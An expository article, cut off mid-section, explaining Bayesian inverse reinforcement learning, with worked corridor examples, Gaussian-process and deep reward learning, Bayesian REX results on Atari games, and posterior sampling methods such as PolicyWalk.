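# Deep Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: inferring an agent's long-term goals from its behaviour

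## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour, and why keep several answers open?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out an agent's goal from a record of its behaviour. The agent can be a driver, a mouse in a maze or a computer program. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a goal, expressed as a numerical reward, and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible, whereas IRL starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward. Some researchers want the reward because it describes the agent's motives. Others want a machine that can do the same task, an aim called apprenticeship learning.

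An agent's behaviour usually fits more than one reward. Bayesian IRL therefore assigns a probability to every candidate reward, and the observer revises those probabilities after seeing more behaviour.

### The task and its values

Nearly all work in the field describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or to each action in a state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

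Later rewards count for less because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value. The discount factor therefore also sets a rough horizon, which is how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

In a small example, an agent starts in cell 4 of a corridor of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. It moves one cell left or right at each step, and its goal is at one of the two ends. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the goal, and no other reward. The observer knows all of this except which end holds the goal, and cannot see the reward. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

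Suppose the goal is on the right. An agent in cell 4 that steps right can arrive on its third move, after two steps of delay, so the choice is worth 0.9² = 0.81. If it steps left first, it has to come back and arrives on its fifth move, for 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. These two numbers are optimal Q-values. The optimal Q-value Q\*(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s now and acts as well as possible from then on. Q-values at neighbouring states obey the Bellman equation:

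$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. For a step right from cell 4, the immediate reward is 0 and the best action in cell 5 is worth 0.9, so the value is again 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Computing Q-values or a policy from a given reward is the forward problem, which in this example takes only counting.

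### Turning the problem round

The inverse problem arose first in control engineering. Engineers usually chose a performance index, a formula that scores how well a system behaves, and then calculated the control law that scored best. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked the opposite question: given a control law, for which index is it the best? In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied Kalman's question to people, asking what criterion a human operator is optimizing if the operator tracks a target optimally. They complained that designers tended to try one index after another until the result looked good, so that the real criterion was the designer's judgement.

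Obermayer and Muckler also saw that any system, even an unstable one, can be called optimal if one is free to choose the index, a problem that has persisted in the field since. To rule out such answers, they adopted Kalman's restrictions, which included linear systems and quadratic indices. When they applied the technique to published models of human operators, the data were inconclusive, though some trends were consistent with people optimising something.

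Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning. The observer must use measurements of an agent's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the environment to determine the reward function the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal in an MDP. The set is large and always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. They chose the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which turns the task into a linear programme that can be solved quickly.

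That preference is reasonable, but nothing in the agent's behaviour supports it. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, declined to choose a single reward function. Their example is a four-state MDP in which the agent's favoured action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The agent may value the state it keeps returning to, or it could equally be trying to reach one of the other two and tolerating the returns. Reporting only one reward function would hide this uncertainty.

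### From actions to probabilities

To weigh candidate rewards, the observer needs a model of how a reward leads to actions. Perfect rationality is a poor model, because a single slip by the agent would then rule out its true goal for good. Ramachandran and Amir assumed instead that actions with higher Q-values are exponentially more likely:

$$P(a\mid s,R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

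This model is called Boltzmann rationality. The sum in the denominator covers all the actions available to the agent, so that the probabilities add up to 1. β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity, the probability that it picks the best action approaches 1. In between, the worse a mistake is, the less often the agent makes it. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) note in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that work of this kind usually assumes β is known.

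The model carries two further assumptions. The agent is pursuing reward and not exploring to find out where reward lies. And its policy stays the same throughout, so that each choice depends on the present state alone. Given both, the probability of a whole demonstration (the recorded sequence of states and actions, written D) is a product with one term per step:

$$P(D\mid R) = \prod_t P(a_t\mid s_t,R)\;p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

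Bayes' rule then turns the probability of the behaviour given a reward into the probability of a reward given the behaviour:

$$P(R\mid D) = \frac{P(D\mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(D\mid R')\,P(R')}$$

P(R) is the prior, the observer's probability for a reward before seeing any behaviour. P(R | D) is the posterior, the probability afterwards. When the candidate rewards form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum.

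The transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) cancel out of this calculation (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose the corridor floor is slippery and each intended move succeeds with probability 0.8. The probability of a recording of three successful moves then includes a factor of 0.8³ = 0.512, whichever end holds the goal. That factor appears in the numerator of Bayes' rule and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The observer still needs the transition probabilities to work out the Q-values.

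Back on the dry floor, let β be 5 and let the observer begin with even odds. The agent steps right. If the goal is on the right, the two Q-values are 0.81 and 0.656, and the probability of that step is

$$\frac{e^{5\times 0.81}}{e^{5\times 0.81}+e^{5\times 0.656}} \approx 0.683$$

If the goal is on the left, the values change places and the probability is 0.317. With equal priors, the posterior for the right-hand goal is 0.683 / (0.683 + 0.317), or about 0.68. The agent steps right again, from cell 5. Under a right-hand goal its options are now worth 0.9 and 0.729, and the step has probability 0.702. Under a left-hand goal stepping right is worth only 0.590, against 0.729 for turning back, and the step has probability 0.333. The posterior becomes

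$$\frac{0.683\times 0.702}{0.683\times 0.702 + 0.317\times 0.333} = \frac{0.479}{0.585} \approx 0.82$$

A third step right, from cell 6, brings it to 0.90.

| Step right from | Its probability if the goal is on the right | Its probability if the goal is on the left | Posterior for the right-hand goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before any step) | | | 0.50 |
| cell 4 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.68 |
| cell 5 | 0.702 | 0.333 | 0.82 |
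| cell 6 | 0.721 | 0.349 | 0.90 |

These figures depend heavily on β. With β = 1, the same three steps bring the posterior only to 0.61, because an agent that erratic might well move right by chance. With β = 20, the first step alone brings it to 0.96.

The sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula depends on the reward. Ramachandran and Amir nevertheless fold it into a constant when they write down the posterior, while the 2024 paper by Bajgar and colleagues keeps it in. Leaving it out of the corridor calculation would raise the observer's confidence after three steps from 0.90 to 0.99, which would understate the chance of being wrong by a factor of about ten.

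The prior needs the same scrutiny. Ramachandran and Amir suggest giving every reward within some range equal probability when the observer has no idea what to expect. A prior concentrated around zero is more sensible if most states probably do not matter. For planning tasks, they propose a prior that puts most of its weight at the extremes, since a few states are goals and the rest are worth little. The corridor prior is far narrower because it allows only two rewards, so observing more footsteps cannot raise the probability of any other goal above zero.

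### What one best guess leaves out

After each of the three steps, the best single guess is that the goal is on the right. An observer who keeps only that guess cannot distinguish a probability of 0.68 from one of 0.90, and the difference can change what the observer should do. Suppose a helper can hold open a door at the right-hand end, which gains 1 if the agent is heading there and loses 5 if it is not. After one step the expected gain is 0.683 − 5 × 0.317, or about −0.90. After two steps it is −0.08, and after three it is about 0.42. The helper should therefore wait until the third step, and it needs the probabilities to work that out.

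Older methods that return a single answer can be seen as a special case of Bayesian inference. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the agent's policy is optimal and fully known to the observer, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the peak of a Bayesian posterior under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards of zero. But posteriors in IRL usually have several peaks, and the highest may not represent the rest, so Ramachandran and Amir preferred the posterior mean. On random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, the mean was closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's answer, and policies based on it lost less value. The observed agents were deliberately imperfect, and one was still learning, so a method designed for optimal agents would be expected to do poorly.

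Their result about acting on the posterior weakens the case for keeping the whole distribution. If all that matters is the average return in the same environment, a learner can keep only the mean reward and plan for that. The value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, so averaging its value over the posterior gives the same number as calculating its value once under the mean reward. The reason to keep the whole distribution has to come from situations where the mean reward is not enough to decide what to do.

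One reason to keep several answers open is that it allows caution. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gave its methods five short demonstrations in each of 100 random grids of 64 cells. The demonstrations covered at most 25 cells, and for many of the others the posterior remained wide, with substantial probability on negative rewards. The paper then compared two policies built on an accurate posterior. One maximised the average return, and the other, more cautious policy maximised the return in the worst tenth of cases. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible, the cautious policy scored 62.1 in those worst cases, against 59.9 for the other, but its average return under the posterior was about four points lower. The 2.2-point gain is smaller than the standard error of either score, so it is weak evidence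 that caution helps. The experiment shows more convincingly that the posterior reflects what the observer doesn't know. The truly optimal policy scored −4.1 in the worst cases under the posterior, because it went straight through cells about which the observer had learned almost nothing. A single estimated reward would have given those cells values without showing how uncertain they were.

An observer can also use the posterior to decide what to ask. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to put a vase in the middle of a table. The person may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a certain cup. The method draws many rewards from the posterior and computes how much the robot's current policy would lose under each one, compared with the best policy for that reward. It then takes a high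 percentile of these losses, such as the 95th. The robot asks for help in the state where this value is highest, and stops asking once the value is below a safety threshold in every state. In simulated grids, this reduced the robot's losses faster than asking at random. A robot with only one best guess could not choose its questions this way, because its policy would already be the best one for that guess and the computed loss would be zero.

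Some earlier methods asked for a demonstration wherever the agent's next action was hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can fail completely. Their test grid contains a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave, so all its actions there are equally good and it picks among them at random. Its next action stays unpredictable however many demonstrations the learner sees, so the older method can query that cell forever and learn nothing. Measuring uncertainty about the reward, or about how much the learner could lose by acting on its estimate of the reward, avoids this problem.

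### Inferring a reward and copying actions

Behavioural cloning skips rewards altogether. It treats each recorded state and action as a training example and learns to predict what the expert would do. It needs no planning and no model of the environment, so it takes much less computation. Its weakness is that a few small errors lead the learner into states the expert didn't visit, for which it has no training examples.

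In the corridor, the recording covers cells 4, 5 and 6, and the agent went right in each. A clone has no data for cell 2, but an observer who assigns probability 0.90 to the right-hand goal can compute that the agent would probably go right there too. If the usual way into cell 7 were blocked and a back passage to it were opened from cell 1, the clone would still go right and hit the wall, while a planner that had inferred the goal would turn round and use the new passage.

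Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this argument with motorway driving, where repeating an expert's path is useless because the traffic is different each time. They wrote that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". How well learned rewards transfer has to be tested, and copying can be hard to beat when the task stays the same. In 2026 experiments by Bajgar and colleagues, a behavioural clone given 20 demonstrations of the Atari game Pong scored 19.1, and their Bayesian method scored 19.7 from the same number, a difference within the noise. On Space Invaders, the Bayesian method scored 701 and the clone 597.

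Good performance is also weak evidence that a learner has found the right reward. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm describes each state by a list of features, such as whether the car is in the middle lane, and looks for a policy whose discounted feature totals match the expert's. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, the policy will do nearly as well as the expert whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may never recover those weights, so it can produce a car that drives well without identifying what the driver cares about.

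A table with one number per cell is enough for the corridor, but camera images and continuous measurements have far too many possible states to list. "Deep" methods replace the table with a neural network that represents either the reward or the Q-values from which the reward can be derived. The network can also give estimates for states that were not in its training data.

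## How can a reward function be learned instead of built from hand-picked features?

Most early IRL methods did not learn a separate reward for every state. Like Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, they took the reward to be a weighted sum of hand-picked features φ, and learned only the weights w:

$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$$

Writing the reward as a weighted sum of features greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed. One of Abbeel and Ng's test grids has 16,384 cells but only 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells, and the number of demonstrations needed for their guarantee depends on the number of features, not cells. The designer also doesn't have to choose the weights. Abbeel and Ng said that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well. However, somebody still has to choose the features,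 and a weighted sum can combine them only linearly.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

Suppose a cell near both a red and a blue object earns 1, a cell near only a red object earns −1, and every other cell earns 0. The designer supplies two features, "near red" and "near blue", each 0 or 1, and the algorithm models the reward as a weighted sum of them plus an optional constant. To match the first three rows of the table below, the constant must be 0, the weight on red −1 and the weight on blue 0. The sum then gives −1 for the cell near both objects, where the true reward is 1. The last column shows the compromise that keeps the largest error as small as possible, with a constant of −0.5, a weight of 0 on red and a weight of 1 on blue.

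| Near red | Near blue | True reward | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | −0.5 |
| yes | no | −1 | −0.5 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.5 |

The weighted sum is wrong by 0.5 in every row and ignores red objects. An agent that planned with it would settle beside any blue object. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm's loss grows at most in proportion to the largest gap between the true reward and the weighted sum. This is reassuring when the gap is small, but here the gap is a quarter of the range of rewards.

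A third feature, "near both", would solve the problem with weights of −1, 0 and 2. But the designer would have to know beforehand that this combination matters, and even nine yes-or-no features have 512 possible settings.

### Gaussian processes

In 2011 Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, kept the hand-picked features but let the reward be a nonlinear function of them. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel sets how closely the rewards of two states go together, given their features x and x′:

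$$k(x,x') = \alpha\,\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_m \lambda_m (x_m-x'_m)^2\Big)$$

Here α is the overall variance of the rewards and λ_m is the importance of feature m. If λ_m is 1, the rewards of two states that differ by 1 in that feature alone have a correlation of about 0.61, and a difference of 3 lowers it to about 0.01. If λ_m is 0, the feature has no effect. The algorithm learns these values from the demonstrations, with a penalty that pushes them towards zero, so it can discard features that don't matter.

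Ordinary Gaussian-process regression starts from measured values, but an IRL observer sees only actions. The algorithm therefore chooses a set of reference points, including the features of every state the expert visited, and treats their rewards, u, as unknowns. It fills in the reward r everywhere else by interpolation, computes how probable the expert's actions are under r, and adjusts u and the kernel settings θ to maximise

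$$\log P(D\mid r) + \log P(u,\theta)$$

The first term rewards agreement with the demonstrations and the second favours simple reward functions.

Levine and colleagues used the maximum-entropy model, a close relative of Boltzmann rationality, for the probability of the actions. Actions with higher Q-values are again exponentially more likely, but a state's value is log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the actions, instead of the Q-value of the best action. The model therefore describes an agent that will keep making noisy choices later. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes such an agent as maximising its reward plus a bonus for randomising between actions.

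The main test was Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. Its reward has the same structure as the red-and-blue example, and its features are the distances to the nearest object of each colour. With 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, the Gaussian process led to policies about as good as those from the true reward. The linear maximum-entropy method could not represent the reward and did worse. Levine and colleagues say they chose their experiments to be hard for linear methods, and that a linear method should do about as well when someone already knows the right features.

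A Gaussian process gives a variance for the reward at every state, which is small near the reference points and larger far from them. An exact calculation would average over all the reward functions compatible with u. Levine and colleagues instead set the variance to zero and kept only the most probable u they found, so their Bayesian model produces a single reward function, the mean, which they also used in new environments. They noted that the variance could support a conservative policy or show where the expert should give more demonstrations, but left both for later work.

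### A neural network trained on visit counts

The kernel is based on the assumption that states with similar features have similar rewards. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) introduces a benchmark called Binaryworld that was designed to violate this assumption. Every cell is red or blue, and a cell's nine features are the colours in the 3 by 3 square around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Changing one cell from red to blue can therefore turn a positive reward negative, while two squares with four blue cells each have the same reward even if they differ in eight places. With an importance of 1 on every feature, the kernel gives a correlation of 0.61 between the rewards of squares that differ in one place and 0.02 between those that differ in eight, which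 is almost the reverse of what the task requires.

Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the kernel with a neural network that takes in a state's features and puts out its reward. Training repeats a loop. The network assigns a reward to every state, and a planner computes the maximum-entropy policy for those rewards. The algorithm then follows that policy forward through the MDP to find how often the agent should visit each state, and compares the result with the expert's visits. The gap is exactly the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward, so the chain rule gives the update for the network's weights θ:

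$$\frac{\partial \log P(D\mid r)}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \big(\mu_{\text{expert}}(s) - \mu_{\text{predicted}}(s)\big)\,\frac{\partial r(s)}{\partial\theta}$$

If the expert visits a cell twice and the current reward predicts half a visit, the error at that cell is +1.5, and back-propagation adjusts the network's weights to raise the cell's reward. If the prediction is too high, back-propagation lowers the reward. Replacing the network with a single linear layer gives the older linear method.

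On Objectworld, the Gaussian process needed fewer demonstrations than the network, which caught up as more were added. On Binaryworld, the network did clearly better. With 128 demonstrations, it reconstructed the reward accurately, while the Gaussian process was right for some feature combinations seen in the demonstrations but wrong for unseen ones. In another experiment, Wulfmeier and colleagues replaced the prepared features with a map showing where each object was, and gave only this map to a five-layer convolutional network. This network needed more demonstrations but approached the performance of the version with ideal features. This is the first result so far in which the algorithm found the features itself, though it did so on toy grids and with a planner that could visit every state.

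The method models randomness in the expert's actions but not uncertainty about the reward. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, acts as a prior, and training maximizes the resulting posterior. The output is therefore a point estimate of the reward, one number for each state.

### Deep Gaussian processes

Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, tried to learn features while keeping the Bayesian treatment. They stacked two Gaussian processes, the first of which turns the supplied features into a new set of hidden features, with some noise, and the second of which turns the hidden features into rewards. States that are far apart in the original features can then be close together in the hidden ones. In Binaryworld, states with different rewards are thoroughly mixed in the original features but form separate clusters in the learned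 ones.

Training should maximise the probability of the demonstrations, averaged over all possible hidden features and rewards. Nobody can compute that average exactly, because the hidden features appear inside the second kernel and the rewards affect the actions only through planning. Jin and colleagues used variational inference, which replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q to raise a lower bound on the quantity of interest. In simplified notation their bound is

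$$\log P(D) \ge \log P(D\mid\tilde r) + \log p(\tilde f) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(V)\,\|\,p(V)\big) - \tfrac{\nu}{2}T + c$$

The first term measures how well the estimated reward r̃ explains the actions. The second compares f̃, the estimated rewards at the reference points, with their prior. The KL divergence penalizes moving the distribution of V, the hidden features at the first layer's reference points, away from the prior. T is the total variance of the hidden features, ν is the noise precision, and c depends only on the noise and the size of the problem.

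q gives V a full Gaussian distribution but fixes f̃ at a single point, so the method can't represent uncertainty about f̃. The demonstrations enter only through the first term, which uses the means of the hidden features, so more behaviour can change the spread of those features only indirectly, through the kernel and noise settings. At prediction time, Jin and colleagues skipped the full average because of the computation it required and used point estimates in both layers. Their method therefore also gives the user one reward function. The benefit of the Bayesian treatment is protection against overfitting during training.

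That protection seems to help. With 128 demonstrations in Binaryworld, the deep Gaussian process recovered the reward more accurately than the single-layer version, and in a driving simulator it gave the policies closest to optimal. Jin and colleagues argue that most deep models need too much data for IRL. But they compared their method only with linear methods and the single-layer Gaussian process, so their results do not show that it needs less data than Wulfmeier and colleagues' network.

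### Bayesian reward extrapolation

Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in relatively simple environments such as small, discrete MDPs, while maximum-entropy methods had scaled to simulated robots. The obstacle is planning, because the probability of an action depends on Q-values, and these must be solved for again with every candidate reward. In an Atari game, solving for them once takes hours of reinforcement learning. Methods such as AVRIL and QVIRL approximate the Q-values with a network.

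Bayesian reward extrapolation, or Bayesian REX, avoids the problem by learning from judgements about which of two demonstrations is better. It never computes how likely an action was. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) introduced the method, and *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) developed it further.

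The first step is to learn an embedding, a network that turns each state into a short list of numbers φ(s). In the 2020 version, the network takes four consecutive game frames and outputs 64 numbers. It trains on the demonstrations with several tasks at once. From the embeddings, it must reconstruct the original frames and predict which action came between two frames, what the next embedding will be, how many steps separate two frames, and which of two snippets comes from the better demonstration. Each task makes the 64 numbers encode different information. For example, predicting the action requires information about the agent's own movement, and predicting the time between frames requires some measure of progress.

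The second step freezes this network. The reward is then w·φ(s), which is again a weighted sum, but of learned features. The third step adds up φ(s) over all the states in a trajectory τ to get the trajectory's feature sum Φ_τ. The trajectory's total reward under any weights w is w·Φ_τ, so the frames need to go through the network only once.

The last step draws samples of w. For a pair in which someone ranked trajectory A above trajectory B, the likelihood is

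$$P(A \succ B\mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\Phi_A}}{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\Phi_A}+e^{\beta\,w\cdot\Phi_B}}$$

This ranking model has the same form as Boltzmann rationality, but it compares whole trajectories instead of actions, and β measures how reliable the rankings are. Suppose there are two features, whose sums are (3, 1) for trajectory A and (1, 4) for trajectory B, and β is 1. Under the weights (1, −0.5), A has a return of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and B has a return of 1 − 2 = −1, so the probability that A ranks higher is 1/(1 + e^−3.5), or about 0.97. Under the weights (0.2, 0.5), the returns are 1.1 and 2.2, and the probability is about 0.25. If these were the only two candidate weightings and they started out equally likely, seeing A ranked above B would raise the probability of the first from 0.5 to about 0.80.

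With 64 weights, there are too many candidates to list, so the algorithm uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a guided random walk. It makes a small random change to the current w, rescales the result to length 1, and scores it by multiplying the prior by the likelihoods of all the ranked pairs. If the proposal scores higher than the current w, the algorithm accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the proposal with a probability equal to the ratio of its score to the current one. In the long run, the walk visits weights in proportion to their posterior probability. With 66 ranked pairs, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Brown and colleagues estimate that a single sample from standard Bayesian IRL takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century.

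Rankings can replace good demonstrations, but standard Bayesian IRL makes better use of optimal demonstrations that have no human ranking. In small grids with known features, Bayesian REX had an average loss of 0.006 with 20 ranked random trajectories, while standard Bayesian IRL had 0.009 with 20 optimal demonstrations. When Bayesian REX was given the 20 optimal demonstrations without a human ranking, it had to rank them above random behaviour, and its loss was 0.034.

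### The Atari results

Brown and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games. The 12 demonstrations for each game came from a partly trained program and were mostly poor. The researchers hid the score and the number of lives from the learner, but used the true scores to rank the two demonstrations in each of the 66 possible pairs. They drew 200,000 posterior samples, trained one agent on the mean reward and another on the most probable reward, and averaged the game scores over 30 runs. They compared the results with those of two other methods, T-REX and GAIL. T-REX is an earlier method that learns a single reward from the same kind of rankings. GAIL imitates the demonstrator's distribution of states and actions, and received ten demonstrations comparable to the best of the 12.

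| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward, 2020 | Most probable reward, 2020 | Mean reward, 2019 version | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 879 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 450 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 967 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,438 | 1,033 | 370 |

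The agents trained on the mean reward beat the best demonstration in every game, so the learned reward did more than describe the demonstrations. Their results were close to even with T-REX's, and the averages for Beam Rider and Space Invaders vary widely between runs. The results also don't settle whether the mean reward is a better choice than the most probable one. The mean did far better in Enduro, but the most probable reward did better in four out of five games in the 2019 experiments. All 66 labels were also correct, which one can't expect from a human judge.

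The posterior was useful for catching policies that exploit errors in the learned reward. Brown and colleagues evaluated an idle policy that presses nothing, which in Beam Rider survives for 99,994 steps and scores zero. Its mean predicted return was 102.5, against 57.6 for the best of four policies that played the game. But its predicted return varied widely across posterior samples, and its fifth percentile was −1,557, against 7.9 for the weakest of the four. Checking the lower tail would therefore have led someone to reject a policy they would have picked from the mean alone.

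The same check failed in Seaquest, where the idle policy's fifth percentile was 842.5 and no policy that played the game had one above 25.4. In Breakout, an agent that scored 401 had a fifth percentile of −370, far below the idle policy's 1.0, probably because no demonstration had ever reached the top rows of bricks. Adding a ranked example of idling in Seaquest, and one example of each policy in Breakout, corrected both orderings. This required no new embedding, so the frozen features could already represent the difference, but the original rankings contained too little information about such behaviour.

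### What freezing the embedding loses

Once the network is frozen, the posterior covers only weighted sums of its outputs. If the embedding records "near red" and "near blue" but not their combination, the error of 0.5 from the earlier example returns. More rankings will not remove this error, but will narrow the posterior around the best reward the embedding can represent, so the reported confidence in a wrong answer will grow. Brown and colleagues say that their safety bounds hold only with good features, accurate preferences and a random walk that explores the posterior quickly, and they list detecting a missing feature as future work.

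The results depend heavily on which tasks are used to train the embedding. Brown and Niekum trained the 2019 embedding on rankings alone and suspected that its features had overfitted to them. In the 2020 tests, leaving out the rankings reduced the Enduro score to zero and the Beam Rider score to below 200. Leaving out the other tasks lowered the Beam Rider score but raised the Space Invaders score. The posterior reflects none of this variation because it is computed as if the embedding were certain.

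Features can also track something that merely accompanies success. One of the researchers played Space Invaders in several deliberately odd ways. A game in which the player hid behind a barrier and scored zero got a mean predicted return of 83.0, while one in which the player shot only some columns of aliens and scored 315 got 56.2. Hiding kept the player alive longer. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the three highest-scoring games had the highest predicted returns.

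To include uncertainty about the features, Brown and colleagues trained an ensemble of five T-REX networks from different random starts. In Seaquest, the ensemble placed the idle policy far below all the others, whereas Bayesian REX had placed it first. But the ensemble also ranked the weakest of the four playing policies above the other three, which scored more than twice as much, and an agent trained on the ensemble's reward scored zero. Sampling every weight in a single network would include this uncertainty more directly, but each step of the random walk would require running every frame of every demonstration through the network again.

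## How is the posterior computed when every candidate reward poses a new planning problem?

Bayesian REX can skip planning because someone has ranked the demonstrations. Without rankings, the observer has to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward. The corridor had only two candidates, but in a 64-cell grid where each cell's reward is unknown, each candidate is a list of 64 numbers. A random walk over these lists may visit many thousands of them.

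The forward problem is slow because the Bellman equation defines each Q-value in terms of other Q-values. A standard planner starts from a guess, applies the equation to every state and action, and repeats until the values barely change. Each sweep is guaranteed only to reduce the error to γ times its previous value, so cutting the error to a thousandth can take 66 sweeps when γ is 0.9 and 688 when it is 0.99.

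### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir reduced the cost by reusing the previous plan. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves between neighbouring points on a grid of reward functions. It starts at a random reward function R and finds the best policy π for it. Then it picks a neighbour R̃ at random and works out how the old policy would do under the new rewards. When the policy is fixed, the values of the states are a linear function of the rewards:

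$$V^\pi = (I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R$$

Here T^π contains the probabilities of moving between states under π. The calculation takes little compute because it doesn't search for the best action. If no action in any state has a higher Q-value than the one π chooses, π is still optimal and the sampler can use the Q-values already computed. Otherwise the planner restarts from π and usually finishes in a few steps, since a small change in the rewards tends to change the best action in only a few states. The walk then accepts or rejects R̃ by the same rule as Bayesian REX.

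Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs to get close to the posterior grows only with the square of the number of states, N. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. Shrinking the rewards changes the Boltzmann probabilities, although Ramachandran and Amir say the requirement is hardly a restriction because multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If β stays fixed, the modelled expert becomes more random as the environment grows. Raising β to compensate makes the bound on the number of steps exponential in N, so the theorem is of little use for a competent expert in a large environment.

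### Planning in advance

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved the planning to before the inference. They choose a set of training rewards, find a good policy for each, and record what agents with those policies do. This gives a training set of states, actions and known rewards (s_j, a_j, R_j). The probability of an expert's recorded state and action under a new candidate R is then a weighted average over the training set:

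$$\hat p(s,a\mid R)=\frac{\sum_j K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)\,K'(R,R_j)}{\sum_j K'(R,R_j)}$$

K and K′ are Gaussian kernels, which are large for similar items and close to zero for dissimilar ones. Suppose the training set has equally many records from two rewards, A and B, and K counts only exact matches. The expert's move makes up 30 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's. If the candidate reward's similarity to A and B gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the estimated likelihood of the move under the candidate is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26. The sampler can score any number of candidates this way without planning again.

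Mandyam and colleagues proved that, as both the training set and the expert's record grow without limit, the posterior concentrates on the rewards that predict the same behaviour as the true one. The proof requires the training rewards to cover the whole space of candidates, which is hard to achieve. Even with only three reward levels per cell, a grid of 25 cells has about 850 billion possible reward functions. In a 2-by-2 grid, the method's posterior was comparable to that of the original Bayesian IRL algorithm. In a 5-by-5 grid, the posterior's average reward was highest in the correct corner but clearly wrong in some other cells.

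For larger problems, Mandyam and colleagues went back to a weighted sum of features. In a 10-by-10 grid they inferred two weights, one for each coordinate of the agent's position, instead of 100 separate rewards. In a simulated sepsis ward they trained a network to compress 47 numbers describing the patient and treatment into three features. Their posterior then has the same weakness as Bayesian REX's, because it includes no uncertainty about the features.

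Their second reason for avoiding Q-values is that likelihoods based on them may break the rules of rational updating. Their counterexample is an artificial piecewise-linear function, and the objection applies to unnormalised scores used as likelihoods. If the denominator is kept, the Boltzmann formula gives a proper probability distribution over actions, and Bayes' rule applies as usual. The amount of computation that planning takes is a better argument for their method.

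### ValueWalk

Getting from rewards to Q-values takes many sweeps, but getting back takes one subtraction:

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

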